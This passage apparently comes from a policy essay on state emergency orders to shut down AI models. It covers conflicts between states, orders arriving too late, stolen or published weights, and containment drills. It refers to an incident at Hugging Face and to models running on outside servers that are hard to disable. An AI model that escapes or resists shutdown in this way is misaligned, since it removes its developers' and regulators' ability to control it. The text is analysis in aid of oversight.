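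Still, the industry has a point about emergency orders. If California ordered a shutdown and New York examined the same evidence and disagreed, the developer might have to obey the stricter state everywhere, because it can't always run a model in one state and not another. States could reduce this problem by choosing one state to lead on each incident, but a national regulator would handle it better.

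The most serious objection is that orders may come too late. Even a 48-hour report would have arrived after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, or the developer has published them, an order to the developer can't bring back the copies.

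In fast incidents, the developer has to be able to stop its own agents without waiting for an official, so the state's main job is to check beforehand that it can. The proposed containment drills would help with this. A restriction on releasing weights has to come before publication, when officials have the least evidence that the model is dangerous, so they would have to rely on tests of the unreleased model and on reports of earlier incidents that the developer's other models caused.
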